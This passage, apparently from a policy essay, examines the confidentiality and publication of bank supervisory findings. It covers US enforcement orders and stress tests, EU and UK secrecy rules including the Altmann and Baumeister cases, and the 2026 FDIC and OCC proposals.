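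A week later in Bangkok, Bowman said that SVB had received 54 MRAs and MRIAs from 2019 until it failed, and that none had addressed its core interest rate and liquidity risks (The Ritz Herald's *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*). The second claim is hard to reconcile with the 2019 MRA on liquidity, since a finding that a bank has no proper plan for volatile deposits is surely about liquidity risk. Perhaps she meant that the findings criticised SVB's procedures without demanding that it hold fewer long-term bonds or attract steadier deposits, which would be a fair criticism of the examiners.

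Bowman also backs the proposal to stop the management score from determining the CAMELS composite by itself and wants more weight on material financial risks, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026). In August 2022, examiners scored SVB's management at 3 and every other component of its rating at 2. Under these changes, SVB might have kept a satisfactory composite rating until it failed, unless the stronger focus on financial risk had also led examiners to lower its scores for liquidity and market risk.

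## Supervisory findings that are made public

American regulators also publish some findings about banks that are still open. They have had to publish formal enforcement orders since 1989, and the Federal Reserve has published stress test results for named banks since 2009. Economists have studied how investors, depositors and regulators reacted to these disclosures.

### How enforcement orders became public

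Regulators have issued enforcement orders against banks since 1966, but for more than twenty years they normally kept the orders secret. Kleymenova and Tomy (2019), in *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions*, trace the end of this secrecy to the bank failures of the 1980s, which drained the FDIC's insurance fund. The FDIC's chairman, William Isaac, wanted depositors and investors to do more to discipline banks, and in 1985 the agency proposed to publish its orders. Banks objected that publication would cause runs. Only 57 of the 768 comment letters supported the proposal, and it stalled.

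Congress required publication four years later, in a 1989 law that dealt mainly with the collapse of the savings and loan industry. It was a very risky time to start, because more than 100 insured banks were failing every year. The law covered only final orders, so a bank could avoid publicity by negotiating a "written agreement" with its regulator instead. Congress closed that loophole in November 1990.

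Section 1818(u) of the U.S. Code's banking title, as printed in govinfo's *Title 12*, now requires each agency to publish its final orders and enforceable agreements every month. An agency may withhold an agreement if it decides that publication would be against the public interest. It may not withhold a final order, but it can delay one for "a reasonable time" if it determines in writing that publication would seriously threaten a bank's safety and soundness. Congress therefore treated the fear of runs as a reason to delay publication, and only when an agency could say that a particular bank was in danger. FOIA Exemption 8, by contrast, covers every examination report whether or not anyone expects a run.

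Until 1998, an agency that withheld an agreement also had to send Congress a written report on its decision at the end of the quarter. Congress repealed that requirement, which makes it harder to know how often the agencies use the exception.

Section 1818(u) does not make CAMELS ratings or MRAs public. Its only requirement for informal agreements is that the agencies keep records of them for six years. There is a reasonable case for treating orders differently. An order is a legal command that a bank can contest at a hearing, and the public has an interest in seeing how the government uses its power to coerce. A rating is an opinion that a bank can do much less to challenge. Publishing ratings would also label every bank in the country, whereas orders concern only the few that regulators think need one.

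In practice, however, anyone who reads an order can guess that the bank is probably rated 4 or 5, the two lowest ratings. Between 1980 and 1995, the FDIC imposed 2,398 formal actions for unsafe or unsound banking, and 89% of them were against banks with one of those ratings, according to an earlier study cited in *The Impact of Greater Bank Disclosure Amidst a Banking Crisis* (Jordan, Peek and Rosengren, 1999). Regulators have therefore been publishing something close to the worst ratings since 1989, and Jordan and colleagues examined whether this caused the runs that banks had predicted.

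### How investors and depositors reacted

Jordan and colleagues identified the listed holding companies of banks that had at least $300 million in assets and were subject to formal actions from 1989 to 1994. They searched news archives for the first announcement of each action, since the companies usually announced it before the regulator did. Their final sample was 35 companies, after they dropped those that had other big news in the same three days, such as a merger, and those whose shares rarely traded or had already fallen below $2.

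The study estimated how each company's shares normally moved with the market, then compared this prediction with their actual performance from the day before the announcement to the day after. On average, the shares did about 5% worse than predicted. A quarter of the companies lost more than 9% of their value in those three days. The prices did not recover, and after a month the shares had done more than 8% worse than the market.

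Depositors reacted less than investors. Total deposits fell by an average of 1.7% in the quarter of the announcement. Large time deposits, which have a fixed term and are more likely to exceed the insurance limit, fell by 10.3%, while money in checking and similar accounts rose slightly. Many of the banks survived, and the failures generally came well after the announcement.

A company's share price fell more after an order was published if the company had reported fewer losses beforehand. Shares in the four companies that had reported no quarterly losses in the previous year fell by 8.4% relative to the prediction. Shares in the nine that had reported three losing quarters fell by only 1.4%, but they had already done about 73% worse than those of other banks in the region over the year before the order. Orders therefore gave investors the most new information about banks that had disclosed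 little themselves.

Contagion mostly affected banks with many commercial property loans. When Bank of Boston became the first bank in New England to announce an order, shares in rival New England banks fell by an average of 2.6%. Shares fell by about 6% in the one-third of those rivals with the most commercial property loans, and hardly at all in the one-third with the fewest. Investors seem to have learned that examiners were worried about property loans and checked which other banks had made them, rather than panicking.

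These results are reassuring, but they come from banks whose depositors were mostly insured, at a time when customers could not move money by phone. Depositors at a bank like SVB, most of them uninsured, could react very differently to the same announcement. The study also left out some of the weakest companies by excluding those with shares priced below $2, and it had no comparison group of banks whose orders were kept secret.

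Ratings are presumably informative even when nobody publishes them. Berger and Davies reached this conclusion in *The Information Content of Bank Examinations* (1998) by examining share prices around confidential changes in bank ratings. Downgrades appeared to reveal bad news that investors did not have, while upgrades had no matching effect. This is probably because managers announce good news themselves, while examiners make banks disclose bad news, such as loans that borrowers will not repay. Some of the information in a confidential downgrade therefore reaches investors through the bank's accounts, but later and without the examiners' reasons.

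### How publication changed the regulators

Kleymenova and Tomy compared published orders with earlier secret ones. They requested the secret orders from the FDIC and the National Archives under FOIA, without success. But when a regulator lifted an old order after August 1989, it had to publish a termination notice that named the bank and gave the date of the original order. Kleymenova and Tomy used these notices to reconstruct part of the secret record.

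Kleymenova and Tomy found in a 2019 draft that regulators were five times more likely to issue an order once they had to publish it. This figure is probably too high, because the method relied on termination notices and so undercounts the secret orders. An order issued in 1986 and lifted in 1988, for example, left no notice to find. Kleymenova and Tomy tried to limit the problem by going back only four years, since banks typically take two to four years to resolve an order. For later versions, they also collected some orders from 1983 and 1984 at the National Archives.

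The later versions, including *Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022) in the *Journal of Accounting Research*, still found more orders and earlier intervention. Publishing the orders therefore seems to have made regulators act sooner, whereas defenders of secrecy would expect it to make them timid.

Publication also led regulators to rely more on signs that anyone could see in a bank's accounts, such as bad loans. Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny* gives figures from a later draft, which compares a bank with many nonperforming assets (the 75th percentile) with one that has few (the 25th). The bank with more was 1.48 times as likely to receive an order before 1989, and 1.75 times as likely afterwards. A regulator who expects criticism may prefer cases that are easy to defend. This is a drawback, because examiners' main advantage over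 everyone else is that they can see what is not in the accounts.

The orders became 46% longer, used more boilerplate, and required another 5.5 years of education to understand. In the 2019 draft, the average order from 1990 to 2017 took more than 17 years of education to understand, so most depositors would struggle to read one. Fear of exposure may therefore have affected how examiners wrote more than their willingness to act.

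The 1989 law made many other changes to bank regulation, and the savings and loan crisis was still going on, so publication might not be the cause. Kleymenova and Tomy tested this by comparing counties with more and fewer newspapers per resident. After the law, regulators were 40% more likely to issue orders in the counties with more newspapers, and they intervened 31% faster. The crisis and the other reforms don't obviously explain why newspapers would matter. Still, a thinly populated county with two newspapers would score highly on this measure, and its banks may differ from city banks in other ways.

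Publishing enforcement orders had mixed effects on banks. The 2019 draft of Kleymenova and Tomy's *Observing Enforcement* found that total deposits fell by 3.2% to 7% at banks with published orders, relative to banks with secret ones. The 2021 version found that uninsured deposits also fell, especially when newspapers covered the order. Banks with published orders improved their capital ratios and loan quality. But Chicago Booth reports that they were also 36% to 45% more likely to fail than banks with secret orders, and that they failed nearly nine months sooner.

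Whether the higher failure rate is bad depends on which banks failed. Closing a hopeless bank nine months earlier can save the insurance fund money, because losses at such banks tend to grow. If publicity caused the failure of banks that would otherwise have recovered, the old fear of runs was partly justified. The figures don't distinguish between these two kinds of bank, and the higher failure rate is the best evidence for secrecy in this literature.

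Kleymenova and Tomy found in *Disclosure of Supervisory Actions and Deposit Volatility* that depositors who left mostly moved to other banks in the same county or the surrounding ones, and that deposits returned after the regulator lifted the order. Customers seem to have been avoiding a particular bank rather than banks in general, which fits the selective contagion in New England.

### Fewer orders to publish

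When regulators issue fewer orders, the public learns less from a rule that requires publishing them. Brookings' *Why is bank enforcement declining*, by Klein and Connell, counts the published enforcement actions from 2015 to 2025. According to Banking Dive, the three main agencies together issued an average of 341 a year from 2017 to 2019 and 263 a year from 2023 to 2025. The Federal Reserve's annual average fell from 81 to 42 and the FDIC's from 168 to 126, while the OCC's rose from 91 to 95.

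Part of the decline has an innocent explanation, since the number of banks fell by about 30% between 2015 and 2025. But the Federal Reserve lost only 16% of its banks while its actions fell by about half. The drop has since become steeper. Klaros, an advisory firm, counted 116 actions against banks and credit unions in 2024 and 52 in 2025, according to American Banker's *Enforcement is down under Trump. Is that a problem?*. (This count leaves out actions against individual employees.)

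Klein and Connell offer two explanations for the Federal Reserve's numbers. Its banks may be better behaved, or its supervisors may be failing to find or escalate problems. Experts who spoke to American Banker also disagreed about whether regulators had become more lenient or had changed their methods. Outsiders can't settle this because the alternatives to an order are confidential. If an agency replaces ten orders with ten informal agreements, the public record looks the same as if ten banks had fixed their problems.

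### Stress tests

In a stress test, the Federal Reserve imagines a severe recession and uses its own models to estimate how much each large bank would lose and how much capital it would have left. The first published test came during the financial crisis. In early 2009, investors could not tell which big banks were solvent and distrusted nearly all of them. The government tested 19 of the largest and published each bank's results, a major break with normal practice. It also promised capital to any bank that needed it and could not raise it privately.

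Many people credit the publication of the 2009 bank stress test results with calming the markets. Secrecy was doing harm by then, because investors who knew nothing about individual banks assumed the worst about all of them. But 2009 is a poor guide to what publication does on its own, because depositors who read that a bank had done badly also knew that the government had promised to support it with capital.

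The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required regular publication of a summary of stress test results. These results are easier to publish than CAMELS ratings for several reasons. They estimate how banks would fare in a recession that may never come, whereas CAMELS ratings assess a bank's current health and its managers. All the banks face the same scenario and get their results together, so nobody has to explain why a regulator singled out one of them. The tests also cover only large banks, which investors already watch closely.

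Average share price changes can hide whether investors learn anything from stress test results. If one bank's shares rise by 4% after a test and another's fall by 4%, the average change is zero, and a simple study would conclude that investors didn't react. In *Evaluating the information in the Federal Reserve stress tests*, Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2015) instead measured the size of each move, regardless of direction. They found that share prices moved significantly more than usual when the Federal Reserve released stress test information, and that trading volume was also higher. Riskier and more indebted banks seemed to be affected most.

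Flannery and colleagues also checked whether publishing the government's analysis had led private analysts to stop doing their own, which would leave the market dependent on one set of models. They found no evidence that it had. The New York Fed's Hirtle, Kovner and Zeller found in 2016 that investors were still learning new information from the tests. Hirtle and Kovner worked for the Federal Reserve System, which runs the tests, though the approach seems reasonable. It shows that investors react to the results, but not whether they react correctly. A stress test can also only reveal the dangers in its scenario. The severe scenario for 2022 assumed low interest rates, so it would have missed the main risk at SVB.

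### Publishing the models

For years the Federal Reserve published the results of its tests but kept important details of its models secret. Banks disliked the secrecy because the results help determine how much capital they must hold. In December 2024 the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, among others, sued the Federal Reserve to make the process more open. These three groups also defended the secrecy of examination material in the Leopold case. Their positions are compatible, since a model works like a rule that applies to every bank and an examination report concerns only one, but both positions also serve banks' interests.

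In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish its stress test models and invite public comment on the models, major changes to them, and each year's scenarios. In February 2026 it finalized that year's scenarios and decided to leave the capital requirements that depend on the tests unchanged until 2027, which gave it time to consider comments on the models.

*Transparency and Model Evolution in Stress Testing* (Flannery, 2019) opens with George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful. If the Federal Reserve publishes a model, outsiders can find its mistakes and ask for corrections, but banks can also exploit the mistakes that remain. Suppose the model predicts a 3% loss on one kind of loan and a 5% loss on another, when both are equally risky. A bank that knows this can improve its result by making more of the first kind, without becoming any safer. If many banks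 do the same, they will all be exposed to the same mistake.

Publishing a model can make the published results less informative, because a bank that can calculate its result in advance can adjust its loans to get a better one. Showing a bank its examiner's report creates less of this problem, because the examiner can look at something else next year.

### When a bank is better off keeping quiet

The studies of orders and stress tests mostly measure what happens after a regulator has found something. They do not measure whether banks become less willing to share information with it. Edward Simpson Prescott, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, focused on this problem in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* (2008). He argued that supervisors get some of their information from banks, and that banks with bad news have less reason to report it truthfully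 if the supervisor will publish it. Publishing everything could therefore leave both the supervisor and the public knowing less.

Suppose a bank notices that it has made some bad property loans. If it tells its examiner now, cleaning up will cost $10 million. If it keeps quiet, there is a 50% chance that the property market recovers and the problem disappears, and a 50% chance that examiners find the loans later, when cleaning up will cost $30 million. The expected cost of keeping quiet is half of $30 million, or $15 million, so the bank should tell the examiner.

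Suppose the supervisor publishes every finding at once, and the bad publicity costs the bank another $12 million. For a bank worth $240 million, that is 5% of its value, about the average fall that Jordan and colleagues found. Telling the examiner now costs $22 million. Keeping quiet costs half of $42 million, or $21 million, so the bank keeps quiet.

| What happens to the finding | Cost of telling | Expected cost of keeping quiet | Cheaper choice |
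|---|---|---|---|
| It stays confidential | $10 million | $15 million | Tell |
| The supervisor publishes it at once | $22 million | $21 million | Keep quiet |
| The supervisor publishes it two years later, when publicity costs only $3 million | $13 million | $16.5 million | Tell |
| The supervisor publishes it at once, but examiners have a 70% chance of finding the loans | $22 million | $29.4 million | Tell |

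With these numbers, the bank tells the examiner as long as publicity costs less than $10 million. The last row illustrates Judge Wright's reply to the cooperation argument in Heimann, since a bank gains little by hiding what examiners will probably find anyway.

The example also includes the main argument for publication. The bad loans cost the bank $10 million under confidentiality and at least $21 million under immediate publication, so publication gives the bank a much stronger reason not to make them. Publication could therefore lead to fewer problems but make banks hide more of those they have. The theory doesn't establish which effect is larger, and the evidence from orders helps only a little, because regulators issue an order at the end of a long process, usually after examiners have found the problem.

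Goldstein and Sapra dealt with stress tests in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results Be Disclosed?* (2014). They accepted that publication can improve market discipline, but set out several ways in which it can do harm:

- **Banks may lose the chance to share risks.** Two banks that don't know which of them will be hit by a loss can agree to help each other. Once a test reveals which one is in trouble, the healthy bank has no reason to agree.
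- **Managers may work for the test.** They may choose investments that look good in the published results over ones that are better in the long run.
- **Investors may put too much weight on the result.** Each depositor knows that the others have seen the same figure, so even an inaccurate one can start a run.
- **Regulators may learn less from markets.** Share prices can warn a regulator about things it doesn't know, but they become less useful if traders mostly react to what the regulator has published.

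Publication can also affect how hard the regulator works. Kleymenova and Tomy cite Goldstein and Sapra for two opposite predictions. A regulator that cares about its reputation may try harder when outsiders can see what it does, or it may leave some monitoring to the market and collect less private information. The history of enforcement orders gives both some support, since regulators acted sooner but relied more on publicly available figures.

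Goldstein and Leitner showed in *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (2018) that publishing findings can destroy risk-sharing arrangements between banks, but that some publication may be necessary for these arrangements to exist. When banks distrust each other too much to do business, as in early 2009, telling them which ones are sound can restart the market. In calmer times the same announcement might do more harm. Harm is also less likely if the supervisor publishes industry totals instead of figures for each bank, although totals don't help a depositor choose a bank.

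### Proposals to publish more

The bank failures of 2023 revived interest in publishing findings less serious than an order. William Dudley, the former New York Fed president who had commissioned the Beim report, proposed in *If Only We Knew the Problems Facing America's Banks* (Advisor Perspectives, 2024) publishing MRIAs that are expensive to fix or that materially affect a bank's profits and survival. He would also publish "4(m) agreements", under which a bank typically can't make acquisitions or enter new lines of business until it fixes problems with its management or capital. These agreements have sometimes led banks to call off mergers without saying why.

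Dudley was less sure about publishing changes in ratings, because a reader can't always connect a rating to a specific problem. He also worried that if findings were published immediately, supervisors might hesitate to criticise a bank for fear that depositors would leave, according to a passage quoted in Future of Capitalism's *Dudley Pushes Transparency in Bank Regulation* (2024). Regulators did not become more hesitant when they had to publish orders, but an order usually comes after years of private warnings. An MRIA is one of those warnings, and examiners might well soften it if it were public.

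CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (2024) argues for publishing specific aspects of examination ratings, partly because outsiders find it difficult to judge whether examinations are timely and robust. A regulator could partly address this by publishing the date of each examination and how long the bank waited for the results, without disclosing the bank's rating. Depositors would learn little about the bank from this information, but Congress could see how quickly supervisors were working.

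## Secrecy rules for supervisors in the European Union and Britain

Dudley's proposals would have American regulators publish more of the findings that belong to them. European Union and British law puts a duty of secrecy on the regulator and the people who work for it, rather than relying on ownership. In practice, both approaches keep most examination files from the public, but they differ over who can lift the secrecy and whether the bank may disclose information about itself.

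### Article 53

The main EU secrecy rule for bank supervisors is Article 53 of the Capital Requirements Directive, *Directive 2013/36/EU* (European Union, 2013). It requires member states to impose a duty of professional secrecy through their national laws. The duty bars everyone who works or has worked for a bank supervisor, and auditors and experts who act for the supervisor, from disclosing confidential information they receive in supervisory work. These rules remain in the directive's consolidated text of December 2024 (European Union, 2024).

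These people may disclose confidential information only in a summary or aggregate form that does not identify individual banks. The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, publishes such a summary every year. In November 2026 it reported on its annual review of 108 banks. The average overall score was 2.5, and the ECB had imposed new measures to correct weaknesses at 78 of the banks, according to Bentzien (2026), in *EZB*. It also found that 92% of banks had weaknesses in cyber security, the management of outside suppliers or related controls, but did not identify the nine or so that had none.

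Leaving out banks' names does not always keep their information confidential. If a supervisor published the average score of the only two banks in a small country, each bank could work out the other's score.

Article 53 has some exceptions. Supervisors can exchange information with each other and publish stress test results. The duty of secrecy does not override criminal law. When a bank is bankrupt or in compulsory liquidation, confidential information can be disclosed in civil or commercial court proceedings, unless it concerns third parties who tried to rescue the bank.

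Article 53 does not bind the bank or most people who might receive a leak. It would have covered Jason Gross if he had emailed documents out of a European supervisor instead of the New York Fed. It would not have covered Joseph Jiampietro, the Goldman banker, because he did not receive his client's rating through work for a supervisor. Other national laws might still apply to someone like him.

### Altmann

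The two leading European cases on supervisory secrecy concern Phoenix Kapitaldienst, a German investment firm that turned out to be a Ponzi scheme. It collapsed in 2005, and about 30,000 investors lost €600 million. Two former executives went to prison.

In May 2012 Annett Altmann and eight others asked BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, for its documents on Phoenix. BaFin released many of them but withheld internal opinions and correspondence, along with the firm's audit reports, including a special one that Ernst & Young had prepared in 2002. The applicants sued in Frankfurt. The court thought a firm whose business was fraud had no secrets worth protecting, but it asked the EU's highest court whether BaFin could rely on professional secrecy anyway.

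In *Altmann and Others* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it could. The Court reasoned that supervision works only if firms and authorities can be sure that the confidential information they provide will normally stay confidential. This is the cooperation argument again, and the Court cited legal sources for it but no evidence of how firms behave. Phoenix would never cooperate with BaFin again, so the argument had to be about the effect on other firms.

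The Court then held that the law contained a complete list of exceptions, which judges could not add to. The applicants did not seem to fit any of them:

- **Criminal law.** They had made their request after the executives' convictions, so it was not part of a criminal case.
- **Failed firms.** Confidential information about a failed firm can be disclosed in civil or commercial proceedings if it is necessary for them and does not concern third parties. The applicants had instead made a freedom of information request, which is an administrative procedure.

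The result is harsh because neither the fraud nor the firm's failure changed it. An investor might have got a document needed for a civil lawsuit, but no one could get one simply to find out what BaFin had known in 2002.

### Baumeister

Altmann left open which documents were confidential. BaFin had refused a request from Ewald Baumeister, a Phoenix investor, for much the same material: the special audit report, other auditors' reports, and BaFin's internal documents and correspondence.

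Two German courts largely took his side. In 2008 the first ordered BaFin to give him the documents, except those that contained trade secrets or related to Britain's Financial Services Authority. In 2013 an appeal court held that BaFin had to identify trade secrets individually and could not refuse the request in general terms. BaFin appealed again, and Germany's Federal Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice whether everything in a supervisor's file was automatically confidential.

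The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Baumeister* (2018) answered no. The Court pointed out that the law referred repeatedly to "confidential information" and not simply to "information", which implied that supervisors also hold information that is not confidential. It then set a test with two conditions. Information is confidential only if:

1. it is not public; and
2. disclosing it would be likely to harm the person who provided it, a third party, or the proper functioning of supervision.

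The test might protect some parts of the Phoenix file and not others. Anything the firm had already published would fail the first condition. A list of its customers might meet both conditions, because disclosure could hurt the customers. A note on how BaFin chose which firms to inspect might also meet both, because a fraudster could use it to avoid inspection. It is harder to justify withholding an old audit report on a firm in liquidation. The Court left these decisions to the German judges.

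The Court also held that a supervisor must decide whether information is confidential when it handles the request, regardless of how it classified the information on receipt. If a business secret is at least five years old, the supervisor must normally treat it as historical and no longer secret. Anyone who wants to keep it secret must show that it is still an essential part of their commercial position, or a third party's. By 2018, everything Phoenix had given BaFin before collapsing was at least twelve years old.

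Five years is far shorter than the 25-year limit that the OCC has proposed, but the Court's presumption covers only information that is secret because of its commercial value, and not, for example, a supervisor's methods and strategy. A bank's 2015 loan prices would probably lose their protection, while a supervisor could argue that its notes on those loans still reveal its methods. The presumption therefore does more to open up a bank's old data than a supervisor's old opinions. American courts draw a similar line, though for a different reason, when they apply the bank examination privilege, which protects opinions but not facts.

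Baumeister helps the public less than it first appears to. It narrowed the category of confidential information, but it did not change the closed list of exceptions in Altmann or create a right to see any part of a file. Member states may disclose the parts that are not confidential, or they may protect the whole file, in which case an investor gains nothing from the judgment.

The harm condition resembles the American rule under which the government had to explain in Leopold why disclosure would cause harm. But an American agency that can show harm may still release the record, since FOIA Exemption 8 is optional, while a European supervisor that finds harm must refuse unless one of the listed exceptions applies.

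The judgment did create work for BaFin. In internal instructions written after the case, BaFin told the departments that hold a file to judge confidentiality document by document as a rule, and suggested making an index that marks each document as confidential or not. Such an index might have helped the OCC in Wultz, where the agency would not say clearly which documents it considered privileged.

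Both Phoenix cases interpreted a 2004 directive on investment firms, but its secrecy clause closely resembles Article 53. Not every later document uses the harm condition. *Principles for the assessment of confidentiality and professional secrecy* (2022) sets standards for judging national secrecy laws. It describes confidential information as anything people receive in their work for a supervisor that is neither public nor in aggregate form, which would include even a harmless ten-year-old letter.

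In September 2018, three months after Baumeister, the Court held that supervisors may have to disclose secret information to protect someone's rights of defence, or for use in civil or commercial proceedings. National authorities and courts must weigh the competing interests, according to a summary of the Court of Justice of the European Union (2018) press release. This is closer to the American approach, in which a judge can override the bank examination privilege for good cause. The ruling does little for journalists, who are usually not involved in such proceedings.

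### Section 348 and the power to consent

British law gives more weight to the wishes of the people the information concerns. Section 348 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* (2000) covers information about anyone's business or other affairs that a regulator receives for its official functions. The main regulators are the Bank of England, which supervises banks' safety, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers and markets. The section does not cover information that is already lawfully public, or a summary that reveals nothing about a particular person.

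Section 348 binds the regulators, their current and former staff, and the auditors and experts they use. It also binds anyone who obtains confidential information from them "directly or indirectly". A London banker who received a leaked file from a friend at the Bank of England would therefore be bound by Section 348, but would not be bound by Article 53.

Disclosure is lawful if the right people consent. The regulator needs the consent of whoever gave it the information and, if that is somebody else, of the person whom the information concerns. Who that is depends on the document:

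| Information that a British regulator receives | Who must consent to disclosure |
|---|---|
| A bank's forecast of its own cash needs, from the bank | The bank |
| A borrower's loan file, from the bank | The bank and the borrower |
| An employee's report of misconduct by her bank | The employee and the bank |

Under the Federal Reserve's rule, only the Board can consent to disclosure. In Britain, a bank can release the regulator from its duty to keep the bank's own forecast secret, but the regulator still does not have to publish it.

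The Federal Reserve published SVB's ratings without the bank's permission. A British regulator that wanted to publish a similar review, including what the bank had told it, would need either consent, which the bank could refuse, or a legal exception. Managers with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to refuse. The British rule therefore protects a bank's privacy better than the American one, but it gives the regulator less freedom to explain its actions.

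Section 348 refers to information that the British regulator "received", whereas the Federal Reserve's definition also includes information that the Fed creates, which the American rule protects just as strongly. On a literal reading, section 348 would not cover an examiner's opinion that a bank's reserves are too small, because the examiner formed that opinion and did not receive it from anyone. In practice, the opinion would often reveal what the bank had told the examiner, and that part would be covered.

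Britain's Freedom of Information Act does not override section 348, because section 44 of the Act exempts information whose disclosure another law prohibits. The Financial Services Authority, which regulated banks before 2013, relied on this exemption to refuse a request in a case that reached the High Court. Allen & Overy's *Financial Services Authority v Information Commissioner* describes the case.

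Regulators need to share information with each other without seeking consent every time. Section 349 therefore lets the Treasury make regulations that permit disclosure without consent if it helps someone carry out a public function, including a similar function in another country. The regulations can set conditions, such as requiring the regulator to obtain someone's consent, and can restrict how the recipient uses the information.

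The same system applies to a "skilled person", an outside expert who reports on a firm for the regulator. The FCA's *SUP 5.6 Confidential information and privilege* explains that the FCA may give the expert any relevant information the law allows it to share. The expert may pass on confidential information only with lawful authority, such as one of the Treasury's exceptions, or with the consent of the person who supplied it and the person it concerns.

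### What banks disclose about themselves

Article 53 does not bind banks, so a bank in the EU can be much more open about its supervisor's conclusions than an American one. The Dutch bank ABN AMRO announced in a press release that the ECB had raised its "Pillar 2 requirement" for 2026 from 2.25% to 2.60% of its assets, weighted by risk. This requirement is extra capital that a supervisor demands from a particular bank for risks that the standard minimum does not cover well. The bank said the increase was mainly for its interest-only mortgages, on which borrowers don't repay the loan gradually.

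The bank had already published the preliminary figure with its second-quarter 2025 results, so investors learned of the ECB's concern before the decision was final. An American bank would have needed its regulator's permission to tell them this.

Like ABN AMRO, other banks announce their own capital requirements. Deutsche Bank and Commerzbank announced lower requirements for 2027 before the ECB published the overall results of its review, according to cash.ch's *EZB sieht Banken robust trotz Krisen und spricht Warnung aus*. Banks have an obvious reason to announce good news, but they cannot hide a high requirement by keeping quiet, because the ECB also publishes each bank's requirements. The average Pillar 2 requirement for 2026 was around 2.1%, according to the ECB (2025), and any reader could see that ABN AMRO's was higher.

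Publishing these figures seems hard to reconcile with a duty to disclose only aggregates. The Baumeister test offers one way to reconcile them, at least for a figure that the bank has already announced, because public information cannot be confidential. A capital requirement is also a binding decision, like an American enforcement order, but every bank in the ECB's review gets one, whereas an enforcement order singles out a troubled bank. A depositor has much less reason to panic if she reads that her bank's requirement has risen by a third of a percentage point than if she reads that the government has ordered the bank to stop unsafe practices.

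The requirement still reveals part of the supervisor's opinion. It comes from the same review as the bank's score, and a reader who compares it with other banks' requirements can guess which banks worry the ECB. It does not reveal the score or what inspectors wrote about the managers. Article 53 would not stop the bank from publishing either, though other laws might, and a bank with a poor score would have little reason to disclose it.

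European practice is therefore evidence against the idea that any public sign of a supervisor's concern will start a run. It is weaker evidence about publishing ratings or detailed criticisms. A capital requirement also provides a remedy, because the bank must hold more capital against the risk. ABN AMRO reported in the same press release that its main capital ratio was 14.8%, well above the required 11.5%.

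### A finding that crosses a border

A supervisor that shares a finding with another supervisor often keeps some control over who else receives it. For example, Sweden's supervisor might find that a Swedish bank with a branch in Copenhagen has underestimated its losses on Danish property loans, and tell Denmark's supervisor. The ECB would not be involved because neither country uses the euro.

Denmark's supervisor now has the same duty of secrecy as Sweden's. Under Article 54 of the Capital Requirements Directive, it may use the finding to supervise banks, impose penalties, defend its decisions on appeal, and take part in certain court cases under EU banking law. It does not need to ask Sweden each time. Whether it must ask before sharing the finding depends on who wants it:

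| Who wants the finding from Denmark's supervisor | Must Sweden's supervisor agree? | Other main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark's central bank | No | The central bank needs it for its official tasks and must keep it secret |
| The International Monetary Fund, to assess Denmark's financial sector | No | The fund makes a specific, justified request. It receives only aggregate or anonymous data, and must read anything else on the supervisor's premises |
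| A Danish parliamentary inquiry | Yes | Danish law allows it, the inquiry has a precise mandate and strictly needs the finding, and its members must keep it secret |
| An American bank regulator | Yes | A cooperation agreement guarantees secrecy at least as strict as the EU's |

Where Sweden must agree, it has to do so explicitly, and it can limit its agreement to particular purposes. If Sweden lets a Danish inquiry use the finding to investigate how Denmark supervised foreign branches, the inquiry may not reuse it to investigate the property market.

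The rules are less clear if Swedish inspectors made the finding at the branch in Copenhagen. Article 60 lets a parliamentary inquiry see information from an on-site inspection if either the supervisor that disclosed it or the country where the inspection took place consents, so Denmark's consent seems to be enough. But Article 59 also requires Sweden's agreement for information that "originates" in Sweden. It is debatable whether a finding made in Copenhagen does, so a cautious Danish official would ask for Sweden's agreement.

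A member of the public would face the same obstacle in a case about an investment firm. The 2004 directive in Baumeister lets a supervisor that sends information abroad require the recipient not to disclose it without express agreement. The Court held that its new test did not override such protections. An old and harmless document could therefore stay secret because another country's supervisor had asked for secrecy. Promises to foreign regulators had a similar effect in Leopold. The argument that secrecy protects cooperation is stronger between regulators than between a regulator and a bank, because a bank has to answer its examiner's questions, while a foreign supervisor that no longer trusts its counterpart can share less.

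The Swedish bank has no formal say in any of the decisions in the table, but Article 53 does not stop it from announcing the finding itself. It could tell its shareholders about the underestimated losses while Denmark's supervisor was still waiting for permission to tell parliament.

If the bank also has a branch in London and Sweden's supervisor sends the finding to the Bank of England, section 348 requires the Bank of England to get two consents to disclose it, unless one of the Treasury's exceptions applies. One must come from Sweden's supervisor, which supplied the information, and the other from the bank it concerns. The same rule would apply to a finding about an American bank that the Federal Reserve sent to the Bank of England. The Federal Reserve Board could publish that finding against the bank's wishes, but the Bank of England could not publish it with only the Board's consent.

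## The 2026 proposals to loosen the American rules

American secrecy rules bind banks, unlike Article 53, which left ABN AMRO free to tell its investors about the ECB's concerns. On 30 June 2026 the FDIC published a proposal to relax its rules, and the OCC announced its own on 3 August. Both proposals would let a bank show examination findings to more people without asking first, but mostly people it already does business with or might soon. Depositors, journalists and small shareholders would gain much less.

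### The current FDIC and OCC rules

The FDIC's current rule is stricter than the OCC's or the Federal Reserve's. According to the FDIC's *Disclosure of Information* (2026), a bank may discuss findings with its own directors, officers and employees, and may give certain examination materials to its parent company. It must send the FDIC a written request explaining who wants the information and why before it shows a finding to almost anyone else, even an outside lawyer or auditor. The FDIC takes up to two weeks on average to answer. It has long thought that banks should be able to share findings with lawyers, accountants and some business partners, and it routinely approves many kinds of request, but it has left the rule largely unchanged for about 30 years.

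The OCC already lets a national bank show findings to its employees, lawyers, auditors and, in some cases, consultants when its business requires, but the bank needs permission to show them to a merger partner. The rule also refers to the federal statute on theft of government property, which suggests that a banker who shares a finding without permission could go to prison.

### The complaints

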